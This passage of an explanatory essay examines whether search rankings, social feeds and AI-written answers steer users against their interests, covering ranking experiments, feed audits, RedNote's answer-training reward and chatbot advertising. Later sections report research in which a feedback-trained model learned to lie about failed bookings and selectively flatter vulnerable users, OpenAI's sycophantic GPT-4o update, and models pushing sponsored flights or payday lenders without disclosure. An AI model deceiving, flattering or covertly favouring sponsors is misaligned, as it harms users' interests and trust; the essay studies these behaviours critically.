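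Google vowed to appeal after the 2024 ruling, as AdExchanger's *Noteworthy nuggets from the 286-page search antitrust ruling against Google* reported. An appeal could change the finding of monopoly but not what the experiment measured. Mehta's remedies bar Google from exclusive contracts for its search engine and browser but let it keep Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*.

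### Are search ads worth seeing?

So far, ads have appeared as something users put up with. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, tested this view with data from 3.3 million US users of a large, unnamed search engine. For two months in 2017, half of the users saw the usual ads. For the other half, the search engine raised the quality required of ads in the main column, which moved about 17% of main-column ads to the side of the page and replaced them with organic results.

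People who saw the usual ads made 2.47% more searches than people who saw fewer ads, and they also had more search sessions. This suggests that the ads were not only a nuisance. The people who saw the usual ads also clicked on 4.2% more ads and 0.78% fewer organic results, and brought in between 4.3% and 14.6% more revenue.

Extra searches were a bad sign during the Bing bug, but three details make that less likely here. The extra searches began at least a day after the extra ad clicks, so people weren't simply trying again. The difference lasted after the experiment ended. It was also larger among people who had previously used the search engine to look for a competitor, who could most easily have left.

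Sahni and Zhang think that ads fill a gap in the organic results. Ranking relies partly on links from other sites, and even a good new site needs time to collect them. A new headache clinic might be exactly what someone needs and still rank far below the first page. With the usual number of ads, the newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic. Ads also made more difference where organic results had drawn few clicks in the past, and in states where more local businesses had websites. Brin and Page allowed for this exception in 1998, when they wrote that advertisers with something genuinely new would always be willing to pay.

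The experiment compared somewhat more ads with somewhat fewer, so it doesn't show how people would feel about a page with none, or with twice as many. It left out frequent users because a coding error had assigned them to the wrong groups. In *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* (Kinni, 2024), Sahni says that not all search ads are good and that the study has the usual limits of a single sample. The study also treats use as a sign of benefit, so it would count the painkiller ad as a success.

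The result is compatible with Google's decision to cut ads on phones, because whether another ad helps users depends on its quality and on how many ads are already there. Users could welcome another ad on a page with few, high-quality ads but be happier with one fewer on a crowded page.

### Why people stay with Google

By 2020, nearly 90% of US searches went through Google and about 6% through Bing. The court that found Google to be a monopolist also called its search engine the best in the industry, so we can't tell from loyalty alone whether people could leave if the results got worse. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on what keeps people using Google. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop search users and recorded their searches through a browser extension.

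Some participants only had to choose a search engine, and were given help setting it up. Just 1.2% of the Google users chose Bing. Most Google users in this group had little experience of Bing, so their choice isn't a strong endorsement of Google. When Allcott and colleagues offered other Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted and switched. Afterwards, with no more money on offer, a third of those who had switched chose to stay with Bing. Two thirds of those who stayed said it was better than they had expected.

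Another group got $10 to change their default to Bing for only two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Two months later, 46% of those who accepted were still using Bing. Some had come to prefer it, but 42% of those who kept using it said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. Google benefits from the same inertia on every device where it is the default.

Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate what would happen without any of these obstacles. Bing's share of desktop searches would rise from 11% to 24%, and the average person would be better off by about $6 a year. This small gain suggests that most people who use Google prefer it. The estimate leaves out any improvement Google might make if it had to work harder to keep them. Forcing everyone to start with Bing would cost the average person $73 a year, because many would stay with a search engine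 they liked much less. Letting them try Bing first and then asking them to choose would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points and leave people about as well off as before.

The participants had more education and higher incomes than US adults in general, and the experiment didn't cover phones, where switching may be harder. Bing supplied some of the data. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, and one had consulted for Google in litigation.

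For some of the people trying Bing, the browser extension reversed the order of the organic results, so that the last result on each page came first. They noticed, and rated Bing's results as less relevant. But Bing's share among them fell by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop too small to distinguish from chance, though the true drop could have been as large as 9 points. Removing most of Bing's ads for another group made no clear difference either. So people may see that their results have got worse and stay anyway. A reversed list is also about as obvious as a ranking fault can be, and people are much less likely to notice that a helpful page is missing.

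## Do ranking systems in use steer people against their interests?

A company can have an incentive to steer its users and still fail to do it. To show that ranking systems steer people against their interests, researchers have to show that the order of results can change what people choose or believe, and that systems in everyday use do this at their users' expense. Experiments have mostly settled the first point. The evidence for the second is thinner, and much of it comes from social media feeds.

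### Biased results and undecided voters

In 2015, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson published five experiments on what they called the search engine manipulation effect, in which biased search results shift people's voting preferences. Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate. The largest experiment in the United States had 2,100 participants and used a past Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, about whom most of them knew little:

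1. Participants read short biographies of both candidates and said who they would vote for.
2. They researched the candidates on a mock search engine with 30 results spread over five pages.
3. They voted again.

Everyone could open the same 30 results, but the order differed by group. One group saw results favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a third saw the two alternate. To disguise the bias, the researchers put a result favouring the other candidate in third place.

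| Order of results | Chose Gillard before searching | Chose Gillard after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Gillard first | 45% | 70% |
| Alternating | 48% | 54% |
| Abbott first | 45% | 33% |

Since the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the order of the results must have caused most of these differences. Over 91% of participants showed no sign of noticing the bias, though the researchers counted people as noticing it only if they said something about the results had bothered them and then described the bias in their own words.

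Epstein and Robertson summarised the effect as 37.1%, the increase in the number of people who backed whichever candidate their results favoured, from 701 to 961. The net change was 260 people out of 1,400, or 19%, so the 37.1% figure is not the share of voters who changed their minds. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that the measure adds together shifts towards opposing candidates, when a real search engine would favour only one. The figure is still a fair guide to the lead that biased results could create among evenly split voters, since a shift of 19 points turns a tie into a lead of about 37.

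The effect was much smaller when people knew the candidates. During India's 2014 election, the researchers showed 2,150 undecided voters results that favoured one of the three main candidates, and their measure was 10.6%. Zweig calculates that each favoured candidate gained between 2% and 4% of the group. No group saw balanced results, which makes the size of the effect harder to estimate.

Two larger numbers from the paper have circulated widely. The claim that biased results can shift preferences by "20% or more" relies partly on the Indian data after the researchers removed 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argued that a search engine could learn not to show such people biased results. The other number, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the US experiment, one of many overlapping groups they examined. Zweig compares this to throwing a die until a run of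 sixes turns up. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* adds that many voters don't use search engines to learn about candidates. Still, Zweig acknowledges that a shift of 2% to 4% could decide a close election.

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people in the days before Britain's 2015 election. Without a warning, the measured effect was 39.0%. A banner warning that the results were biased reduced it to 22.1%, and also labelling each result with the candidate it favoured reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results prevented the effect.

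Among people who got no warning, the few who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't. Epstein and Robertson had seen signs of this in 2015 and suggested that people trust search engines enough to take a biased order as evidence that the favoured candidate is better. But the researchers couldn't choose who noticed the bias, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how closely they read.

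*Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* (2024) extended the method to topics other than elections and cites 15 earlier works as full or partial replications. In *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025), the measure rose from 14.3% after one biased search to 22.6% after three. This matters for someone who searches about their headaches every week. However, the first of these experiments had only 202 participants.

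These experiments are good evidence that the order of search results can change opinions, but they don't show that any real search engine orders its results this way. In the British experiment, people couldn't change the query, and all 15 results for one candidate came before any for the other. The experiments also can't show harm, because they measured whom people preferred, not whether people were better off. The bias was deliberate, but readers would presumably react the same way if a click table had produced the same order without anyone intending it.

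### Hotels in random order

With real shoppers, the effect of a result's position is harder to separate from that of its quality. The travel site Expedia separated the two in 2012 and 2013 by showing some customers hotels in random order. In *The Power of Rankings*, Ursu (2016) analysed 166,036 searches, some randomly ordered and some ordinary.

Even when hotels were listed in random order, people clicked far more on those near the top. A hotel in the first five places got about 6 more clicks per 100 showings than a similar hotel below twentieth place. But once someone had clicked on a hotel, its position made no difference to whether they booked it, so hotels near the top got more bookings because more people clicked on them.

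When hotels appeared in Expedia's usual order, unlike in the random lists, people who clicked on a top hotel were also more likely to book it than those who clicked on a lower one. This is probably because Expedia had put the more suitable hotels first. Without the random lists, an analyst might have concluded that a high position makes people like a hotel more.

Expedia often put an advertisement for an unnamed, discounted hotel in fifth place, which pushed the next hotel down a place without changing the order of the hotels. People were then less likely to click on the hotel below the advertisement. This suggests that they started at the top because going further down takes effort, and not just because they trusted Expedia's judgement. Ursu (2018) estimated the average cost of each extra place at $1.92, revised from $2.64 in an earlier version.

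These results suggest that steering has a limit, because shoppers judged for themselves any hotel they looked at, though ranking could still keep them from seeing one. A hotel's page also has a price, photographs and reviews, whereas someone reading about painkillers has no easy way to check the page's claims. This may partly explain why the order of results changed opinions of unfamiliar politicians but not the decision to book a hotel.

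Ursu also estimated that ordering Expedia's hotels by their predicted value to the shopper would have nearly doubled the benefit people got from searching, a gain worth $28.69 on average. At least 40% of the gain would have come from less searching. Bookings would also have risen by at least 2.55%, and revenue by as much as 4.59%, so Expedia had no reason to want the worse ranking. It had released the data for a public competition to improve its ranking. The estimates depend on a model of how people search, and the data left out everyone who didn't click on anything.

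### When a feed follows engagement

Feeds offer better evidence about systems in use, because researchers can compare the posts a system picks with what the same person would have seen otherwise. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for 806 users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based system chose for each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the posts in mixed order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

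The posts chosen for engagement were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. People liked the system's selection slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political posts less than the recent ones, by 0.18. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site. So for political posts, the system increased engagement while giving people less of what they said they wanted.

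This study is some of the most direct evidence that a deployed system can favour engagement over users' stated preferences, but it is only modest evidence of harm. A rating given straight after reading a post reflects more thought than a click does, but it may not match what the user would endorse the next day. We also can't tell from the study whether anyone at Twitter intended the result.

The researchers then chose each person's ten favourites from the about 20 posts they had rated. This selection was less angry and partisan, but almost entirely because it left out posts from the other side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Giving people what they ask for might therefore improve their mood but narrow what they read, though a larger pool of posts might have included more civil ones from the other side.

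Ziv Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar gap in a more recent audit of X, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In autumn 2024, they asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They compared each person's answers with the values expressed in posts from accounts that person followed and in posts that X promoted. On a scale from 1 (values in the same order) to −1 (values in the opposite order), the average correlation was 0.30 for posts from followed accounts but −0.15 for promoted posts. The mismatch with promoted posts was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study Republicans' values slightly matched those posts.

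Replies may be part of the explanation. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who replies to posts they disagree with could therefore be shown more of them. The researchers didn't test this explanation by experiment, and their data on what people did came from only 149 participants.

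Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured whether the feed changes people in a lasting way, which neither audit did, in a field experiment on X published in *Nature*. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 Americans in 2023 to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations of Donald Trump. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't move back.

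The accounts people follow probably help to explain why. Nature Asia reports that people on the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those accounts would keep appearing in a chronological feed, so switching off the algorithm doesn't undo its effects. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which the 2025 version of the Twitter study discusses, found no significant effect on how people felt about political opponents. That experiment also took people off an algorithmic feed they were already used to, so it may have missed effects from years before.

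The *Nature* experiment is stronger evidence than any simulation that a deployed system can change its users' political views. But such a change isn't necessarily harmful to the users, and some might endorse their new views on reflection. A randomised experiment also can't show why the feed favoured those posts. Ranking by engagement, a deliberate choice by the company or the mix of people posting could each have had the same effect.

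### Bots that copied real viewers

On YouTube, the best-known worry was that recommendations led people step by step towards extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested this with programs that posed as viewers:

1. Take a real person's viewing history from late 2021 or 2022.
2. Have four bots watch the same 60 videos from it, so that YouTube's system sees four identical viewers.
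3. Let one bot watch the next 60 videos that the person actually chose.
4. Have the others follow recommendations by a fixed rule, such as always taking the top one in the sidebar.
5. Compare how partisan the videos are.

The bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real people had chosen. The difference was small for people who watched mostly centrist news and largest for those who watched the most far-right content. In another test, after bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

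This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that recommendations push viewers toward partisan videos, at least for YouTube after it changed its system in 2019. It doesn't rule out that the earlier system did so. The real viewers had also used YouTube for years, and past recommendations may have influenced the videos they now chose for themselves. If a system had already given someone a taste for partisan videos, the bot that copied them would make the current recommendations look moderate. The study also didn't measure whether people were glad to have watched the videos.

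The Twitter and YouTube findings are compatible. Companies can give different weights to different kinds of engagement, so one company's system could promote angry posts while another's usually offers milder videos.

### Does search do the same?

Web search may be less prone to these problems, partly because people arrive with a question. They also can't reply to a result in anger or follow its author, so a search engine lacks the signals that X's ranking system seems to have learned from. Google's Discover feed, which needs no query, is more like X.

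*Impact of Biased Search Results on User Engagement in Web Search* (Turk, 2021), a master's thesis, tested whether search engines might gain engagement by telling people what they want to hear. Among 376 people with strong opinions, neither results that mostly agreed with them nor results that mostly disagreed made a significant difference to engagement. People seemed to click according to a result's position, whatever the page argued.

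Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, studied 257 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. When the results leaned more heavily against their views, people read more opposing pages but tended to interact less with the results. About 19% of all participants opened no results. A search engine may therefore get some reward for agreeing with people, but these were short tests with little at stake. With billions of searches, a search engine could detect effects far too small for either study to find.

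The best evidence on what a search engine actually shows people comes from *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022). Robertson, the first author, also worked on the voting experiments. During the US elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them and recorded which sites they visited. *Nature* published the study in 2023. According to Northeastern University, it covered about 328,000 results pages from 275 people in the first period and 418 in the second.

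The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did. The preprint gives these gaps between the average scores for strong Republicans and strong Democrats:

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they visited from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

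Google showed the two groups fairly similar news. The gap in 2020 was small, about the same as the one between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Differences in what people typed and in characteristics such as age explained most of the gap. People then picked results that suited their side, and their browsing elsewhere was even more partisan.

Unreliable news was also rare. In 2020, 0.72% of results pages with news included an unreliable site, while 2.03% of visits from Google to news sites went to unreliable ones. The first figure is a share of results pages and the second is a share of visits, so they are only roughly comparable.

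*Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) also suggests that search can broaden what people read. Visits through Google went to news sites whose visitors had more varied political views, with an average variance of 3.59, compared with 2.92 for other visits. But people may use search for different kinds of stories, so Google didn't necessarily cause the difference.

Together these studies are good evidence that Google wasn't trapping people in partisan bubbles, but they provide little evidence about whether it served them well. If Google put the same tumour page first for everyone who searched about a headache, the data would show no gap between Democrats and Republicans and no other sign of a problem. To detect such a problem, researchers would need to compare Google's results with a different ranking and find out which left people better off. The extension data also come from desktop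 computers and predate AI Overviews, so they can't settle how Google's results affect people now.

People's choices also depended partly on the ranking. Robertson and colleagues gave more weight to sites near the top when they scored a page of results, because those sites get most of the clicks. People choose from what they notice, and the voting experiments suggest that the first results can influence what they think of the rest.

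### Who is responsible for bad product reviews?

Search results can also fail people because publishers have learned how to get poor pages to the top. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked the results for 7,392 product-review queries on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. They looked especially at affiliate links, which earn a website a commission when a reader follows them and buys something.

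Only a small share of product reviews on the web used affiliate links, but most of the search results did. Pages with more of these links tended to have simpler text, and all three search engines in the study let through large spam campaigns. Careful reviewers can also earn commission, and the researchers didn't test the products, so they can't tell how many people bought something worse than they would have otherwise.

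A publisher paid for sales has a reason to write whatever ranks well, even if the search company is trying its best to rank useful reviews highly. The publisher's intention is clear enough, but it isn't evidence of the search company's. All three engines had the problem, which also suggests outside pressure, although DuckDuckGo gets many of its results from Bing, so they aren't three independent cases.

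But publishers can only exploit what a ranking system rewards. If long visits help a page rank, a publisher can bury the name of the best vacuum cleaner under 2,000 words of introduction, and the search engine will have helped create the page it then recommends. How hard a search company fights such spam is partly a business decision. If the court was right that Google loses little revenue when its results get worse, spam may cost Google less than it costs the people who buy the wrong vacuum cleaner.

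One way to separate the two causes would be to freeze a ranking system and keep watching its results. If they got worse, publishers would be the likely cause. If a new version of the system made them worse overnight, before publishers could react, the change itself would be at fault. Search companies can run this comparison on their own records, but outsiders usually see only the combined effect.

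## Do AI-written answers change the problem?

Someone who looks up headaches and doubts the first result can scroll down and try the next one. An AI-written answer makes this harder, because a language model selects points from some of the pages and combines them into a single text, so the reader sees few of the alternatives.

An assistant that recommends a hotel also writes the description, so it selects which features to mention and can leave out the price. Expedia's customers could at least judge a hotel for themselves once they had opened its page. The assistant may also be persuasive, especially if it remembers earlier conversations with the same person. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) cites a randomised trial in which GPT-4 was about 1.8 times as persuasive as human debaters when it had personal information about its opponent. Without such information, the advantage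 may disappear. The essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* cites a meta-analysis of eight studies that found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people.

A ranking system can only reorder what other people wrote, but a company that trains a language model on users' reactions can change the text itself until people approve of it.

### The old ranking inside the answer

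A language model that answers searches usually starts from ordinary search results, so the older ranking systems still affect its answers. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave four language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top ten Amazon results for products in 15 categories. The models' recommendations largely followed Amazon's order, and the product at the bottom of Amazon's list never reached the models' top five.

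Amazon may have put the least suitable product last, and the models may have been right to leave it there. Shuffling the lists first, as Expedia did with hotels, would help to show whether the models were judging the products or following the order. If they follow the order, a mistake in the ranking carries over into the answer, where it is harder to spot. For example, a shopper looking at a list of ten cameras can see that the tenth is half the price, but an answer that describes only the best three leaves that camera out.

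### How RedNote trains its answers

RedNote, a Chinese app where people post about shopping, travel and daily life, has a model called SearchLLM that answers searches. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in detail how they trained it. SearchLLM first writes a plan of what the person seems to want, then selects evidence from posts and web pages, and finally writes the answer.

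The training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 versions of each answer, a scoring system rates them, and training makes versions like the better ones more likely. The scores are of two kinds:

- Nine safeguards check for faults such as invented facts, contradictions, gibberish and bad formatting.
- Quality rewards measure whether the answer addresses the question, uses helpful and varied evidence, puts the main point first and avoids repetition.

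Fixed rules check the format and length. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, evaluates most of the other criteria, and human experts calibrate its evaluations. This makes the training objective closer to Google's rater score than to clicks.

If the engineers simply added up the scores, an answer could make up for invented facts with plenty of detail. They multiply the two parts instead:

reward = *B* × *U*

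*B* = [ (*s*₁ + 0.01)/1.01 × … × (*s*₉ + 0.01)/1.01 ]^(1/9)

Each *s* is a safeguard score between 0 and 1, and *U* is a weighted average of the quality scores. The 0.01 keeps the training stable.

An answer that passes all nine safeguards has a *B* of 1. If it fails one completely and passes the other eight, *B* is about 0.60. An otherwise excellent answer with a *U* of 0.9 would then score 0.54, still higher than a mediocre answer with a *U* of 0.5 that passes every safeguard. A second complete failure would lower the first answer's score to 0.32. The paper calls the safeguards "non-negotiable", but the formula sharply lowers the score of an answer that fails one instead of ruling it out.

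The discount seems to have worked fairly well. The average score for avoiding invented facts rose from 0.918 to 0.984, compared with 0.971 when the engineers used a weighted sum. These scores come from the same system used to train the model, but human experts also preferred the model's answers in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries.

RedNote then ran an A/B test, with 10% of its traffic going to each version. Compared with the model already in use, SearchLLM raised "valid consumption" by 1.03% and reduced repeat searches by 2.81%. Valid consumption is the share of sessions in which someone stays on the answer for more than five seconds. Like Google's long clicks, it measures engagement as a proxy for usefulness. A repeat search, in which someone rewords their query straight after seeing the answer, is a proxy for dissatisfaction.

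Both proxies can miss a convincing mistake. In one of the paper's examples, someone asked about lumps on the leaves of a succulent. The older model named the right disease but attributed it to bacteria and recommended antibiotics. SearchLLM correctly attributed it to a fungus and recommended a fungicide. Most people would spend more than five seconds on either answer, and they would have no reason to search again until the plant got worse. RedNote also has people check a sample of answers every day for serious errors, which is more likely to catch a mistake like this.

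### When users do the grading

Companies can also train a model on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give for free. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users:

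1. The model talks to simulated users about personal problems, travel bookings, risky choices or politics.
2. The simulated users rate its replies.
3. Training makes highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated model talks to more users, and the cycle repeats until the ratings stop rising.

Within a few rounds, the model had learned harmful ways to get good ratings. It told users that their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed, and it encouraged people who wanted approval for using drugs.

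At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore ran a version in which only 2% did. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged the susceptible users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else sensible advice.

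An invented example shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 users are susceptible, and the model can be honest or flattering.

| How the model behaves | Thumbs-up from 980 other users | Thumbs-up from 20 susceptible users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 686 | 8 | 694 |
| Flatters everyone | 294 | 18 | 312 |
| Flatters only susceptible users | 686 | 18 | 704 |

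Flattering only the susceptible users raises approval by 1.4%, which would look like a respectable improvement in an A/B test. Any company would notice if its system flattered everyone, because the results would be disastrous.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix in ordinary safety training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and instead tried, more subtly, to talk people out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

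The experiments involved no real users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated ratings were unrealistic. The results are evidence of what a model can learn from ratings, not of how often this happens in practice. They also suggest a risk in giving assistants a memory, because a record of past conversations could serve the same purpose as the notes about each user's character.

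### The GPT-4o update

Real users encountered a milder version of this problem in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it was too eager to please. The following month, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that, besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

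The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI also said that user ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

OpenAI's usual checks didn't stop the release. Its internal evaluations looked good, and the people who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because of the positive results. OpenAI later said this had been the wrong decision.

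This is strong evidence that a company can unintentionally release a system that steers people badly, although OpenAI didn't work out how much of the effect came from the ratings. OpenAI caught the problem quickly because so many people could see it, and flattery aimed at only 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

### How an ad gets next to an answer

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its Free and Go plans, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic. *CHO-BENCH* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) describes how the system works. An advertiser sets a bid, writes a short ad and adds "context hints" about the offer, who might want it and when. ChatGPT ranks the ads by how well they fit the conversation, and an auction that takes relevance into account picks the one that appears below the answer.

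In the standard form of this auction, the platform multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance to get a score. The highest score wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead. Suppose someone asks how to build muscle. A meal-kit company bids $2 with a relevance of 0.6, and a gym bids $3 with a relevance of 0.3. The meal-kit company wins with a score of 1.2 to the gym's 0.9 and pays 0.9/0.6 = $1.50.

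The bids are invented, but ChatGPT did show an ad for high-protein meal kits with an answer about building muscle. The person hadn't asked about meals, but the answer had discussed protein. Such ads were still fairly rare. Zhang and colleagues cite a US study that recorded 3,602 ads in 127,801 conversations, or about three per hundred.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* lists "answer independence" as one of its principles, and OpenAI (2026) repeated that answers would remain independent when it announced an expansion to Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Microsoft also keeps ads separate from Copilot's answers. Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Google said in January 2026 that it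 had no current plans for ads in its separate Gemini app.

CIPPIC objects that ads bring in a second customer, the advertiser, who has more money to spend. OpenAI promises that advertisers can't pay to change an answer, but ads could still affect answers indirectly. Suppose OpenAI tested two styles of answer, and one mentioned more things that people can buy. That style would create more openings for relevant ads. If OpenAI counted ad revenue when choosing which style to launch, that style could win without any advertiser having influenced an answer. Google's firewall between search and ads is meant to prevent this.

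### Ads inside the wording

Researchers have proposed several ways to put ads inside AI-written answers. In the most cautious of these designs, from *Truthful by Omission* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the platform fixes the answer before anyone bids, then attaches ads to its passages. In an earlier design, the model wrote the passages in an order that depended on the bids.

Fixing the order creates a problem for advertisers, because people read from the top and stop at the first ad they click. Liu and colleagues solve this by sometimes leaving out the earlier ads. Suppose there are two ads, and readers who reach either one click on it half the time. If the platform shows the first ad half the time and the second two thirds of the time, both get the same share of clicks:

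first ad: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

second ad: (1 − 0.25) × 2/3 × 0.5 = 0.25

In simulations with several ads, advertisers received on average 89% to 96% of the click value they could have had if the platform could reorder the answer. Keeping bids from influencing the text therefore need not reduce that value much, at least in this model. These figures cover only value to advertisers, and the paper treats answer quality as a separate objective.

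Other designs let the winning ad affect the text. In *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising* (2026), the instructions call for a three-sentence answer that mentions the advertiser once and connects the answer and the ad "very naturally". *Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) turns a number for promotional strength into written instructions for an assistant at a food court. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) instead auctions changes to the model's internal activity, and bigger changes make the brand more prominent in the answer. An outsider who obtained the model's written instructions would find no trace of the ad under this design.

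These are research proposals, and OpenAI says it keeps ads out of its answers. If a company did adopt one, its usual quality checks might not detect a problem. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested a chatbot that inserted personalised ads into its replies, and the chatbot's performance fell by only about 2% on some benchmarks.

Users would also lose the protection of ads blindness if they couldn't tell what was an ad. The US Federal Trade Commission considers an ad deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent or impartial, and *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) applies this policy to AI answers. Disclosure can also change where people want an ad to go in an AI response. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people's preferences shifted when they knew the content was sponsored.

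Companies might prefer AI models to people for judging ad placement because the models are cheaper. But *LLMAdBench* found that even the most consistent models reversed about a quarter of their decisions when the order of the options changed. A small model trained on people's preferences predicted those preferences better than the leading general-purpose models did.

### Do models favour sponsors over users?

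*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models as travel assistants. The models' standing instructions encouraged, but didn't require, them to favour airlines that paid the company a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price.

Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer. When the researchers varied the commission and the user's wealth, most models' recommendations changed with what the flight would cost that user, but less consistently with the commission. This suggests their recommendations came more from following an instruction to promote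 the airline than from trying to maximise the company's profit.

In another test, the user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway. On average, they didn't say it was sponsored in 65% of these cases, though they didn't lie about the flights. Claude 4.5 Opus never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user wanted, but it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

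Maier and colleagues repeated the study with twelve models, ten of which were new to it. The new models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. However, users have to know to ask for one.

Asking for a table helps less when every option is bad. In another test, the researchers instructed the models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial trouble. The ten new models mentioned the lenders or their loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. The researchers counted mentions with a keyword search, which would also count warnings against such loans, but they found few warnings when they read a sample.

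Small details of the method can greatly change the results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, assistants appeared to favour the sponsored flight only 4.7% of the time, because the model classifying their answers had run out of space before it output a classification. Newer models have replaced many of those in both studies, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's assistants. The tests measured what happens when a company tells its model to favour sponsors, which OpenAI says it doesn't do. They show that a company could get a model to favour sponsors with a mild instruction, and that many users wouldn't learn that the recommendation was sponsored.

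### Could an assistant serve people better than clicks do?

An assistant could understand what someone wants much better than a system that only sees their clicks, because it can ask them questions. If someone says they have headaches every day, the assistant can ask how often they take ibuprofen, and then explain that the tablets may be causing the headaches.

SearchLLM's planning stage is a modest step in this direction. In January 2026, someone asked when they could listen to a song for free. The older model's answer directed them to a radio premiere that had taken place the previous August. SearchLLM's answer took into account that the premiere was over and suggested places where they could hear the song now. The fall in repeat searches also suggests that more people got what they needed the first time with the new model.

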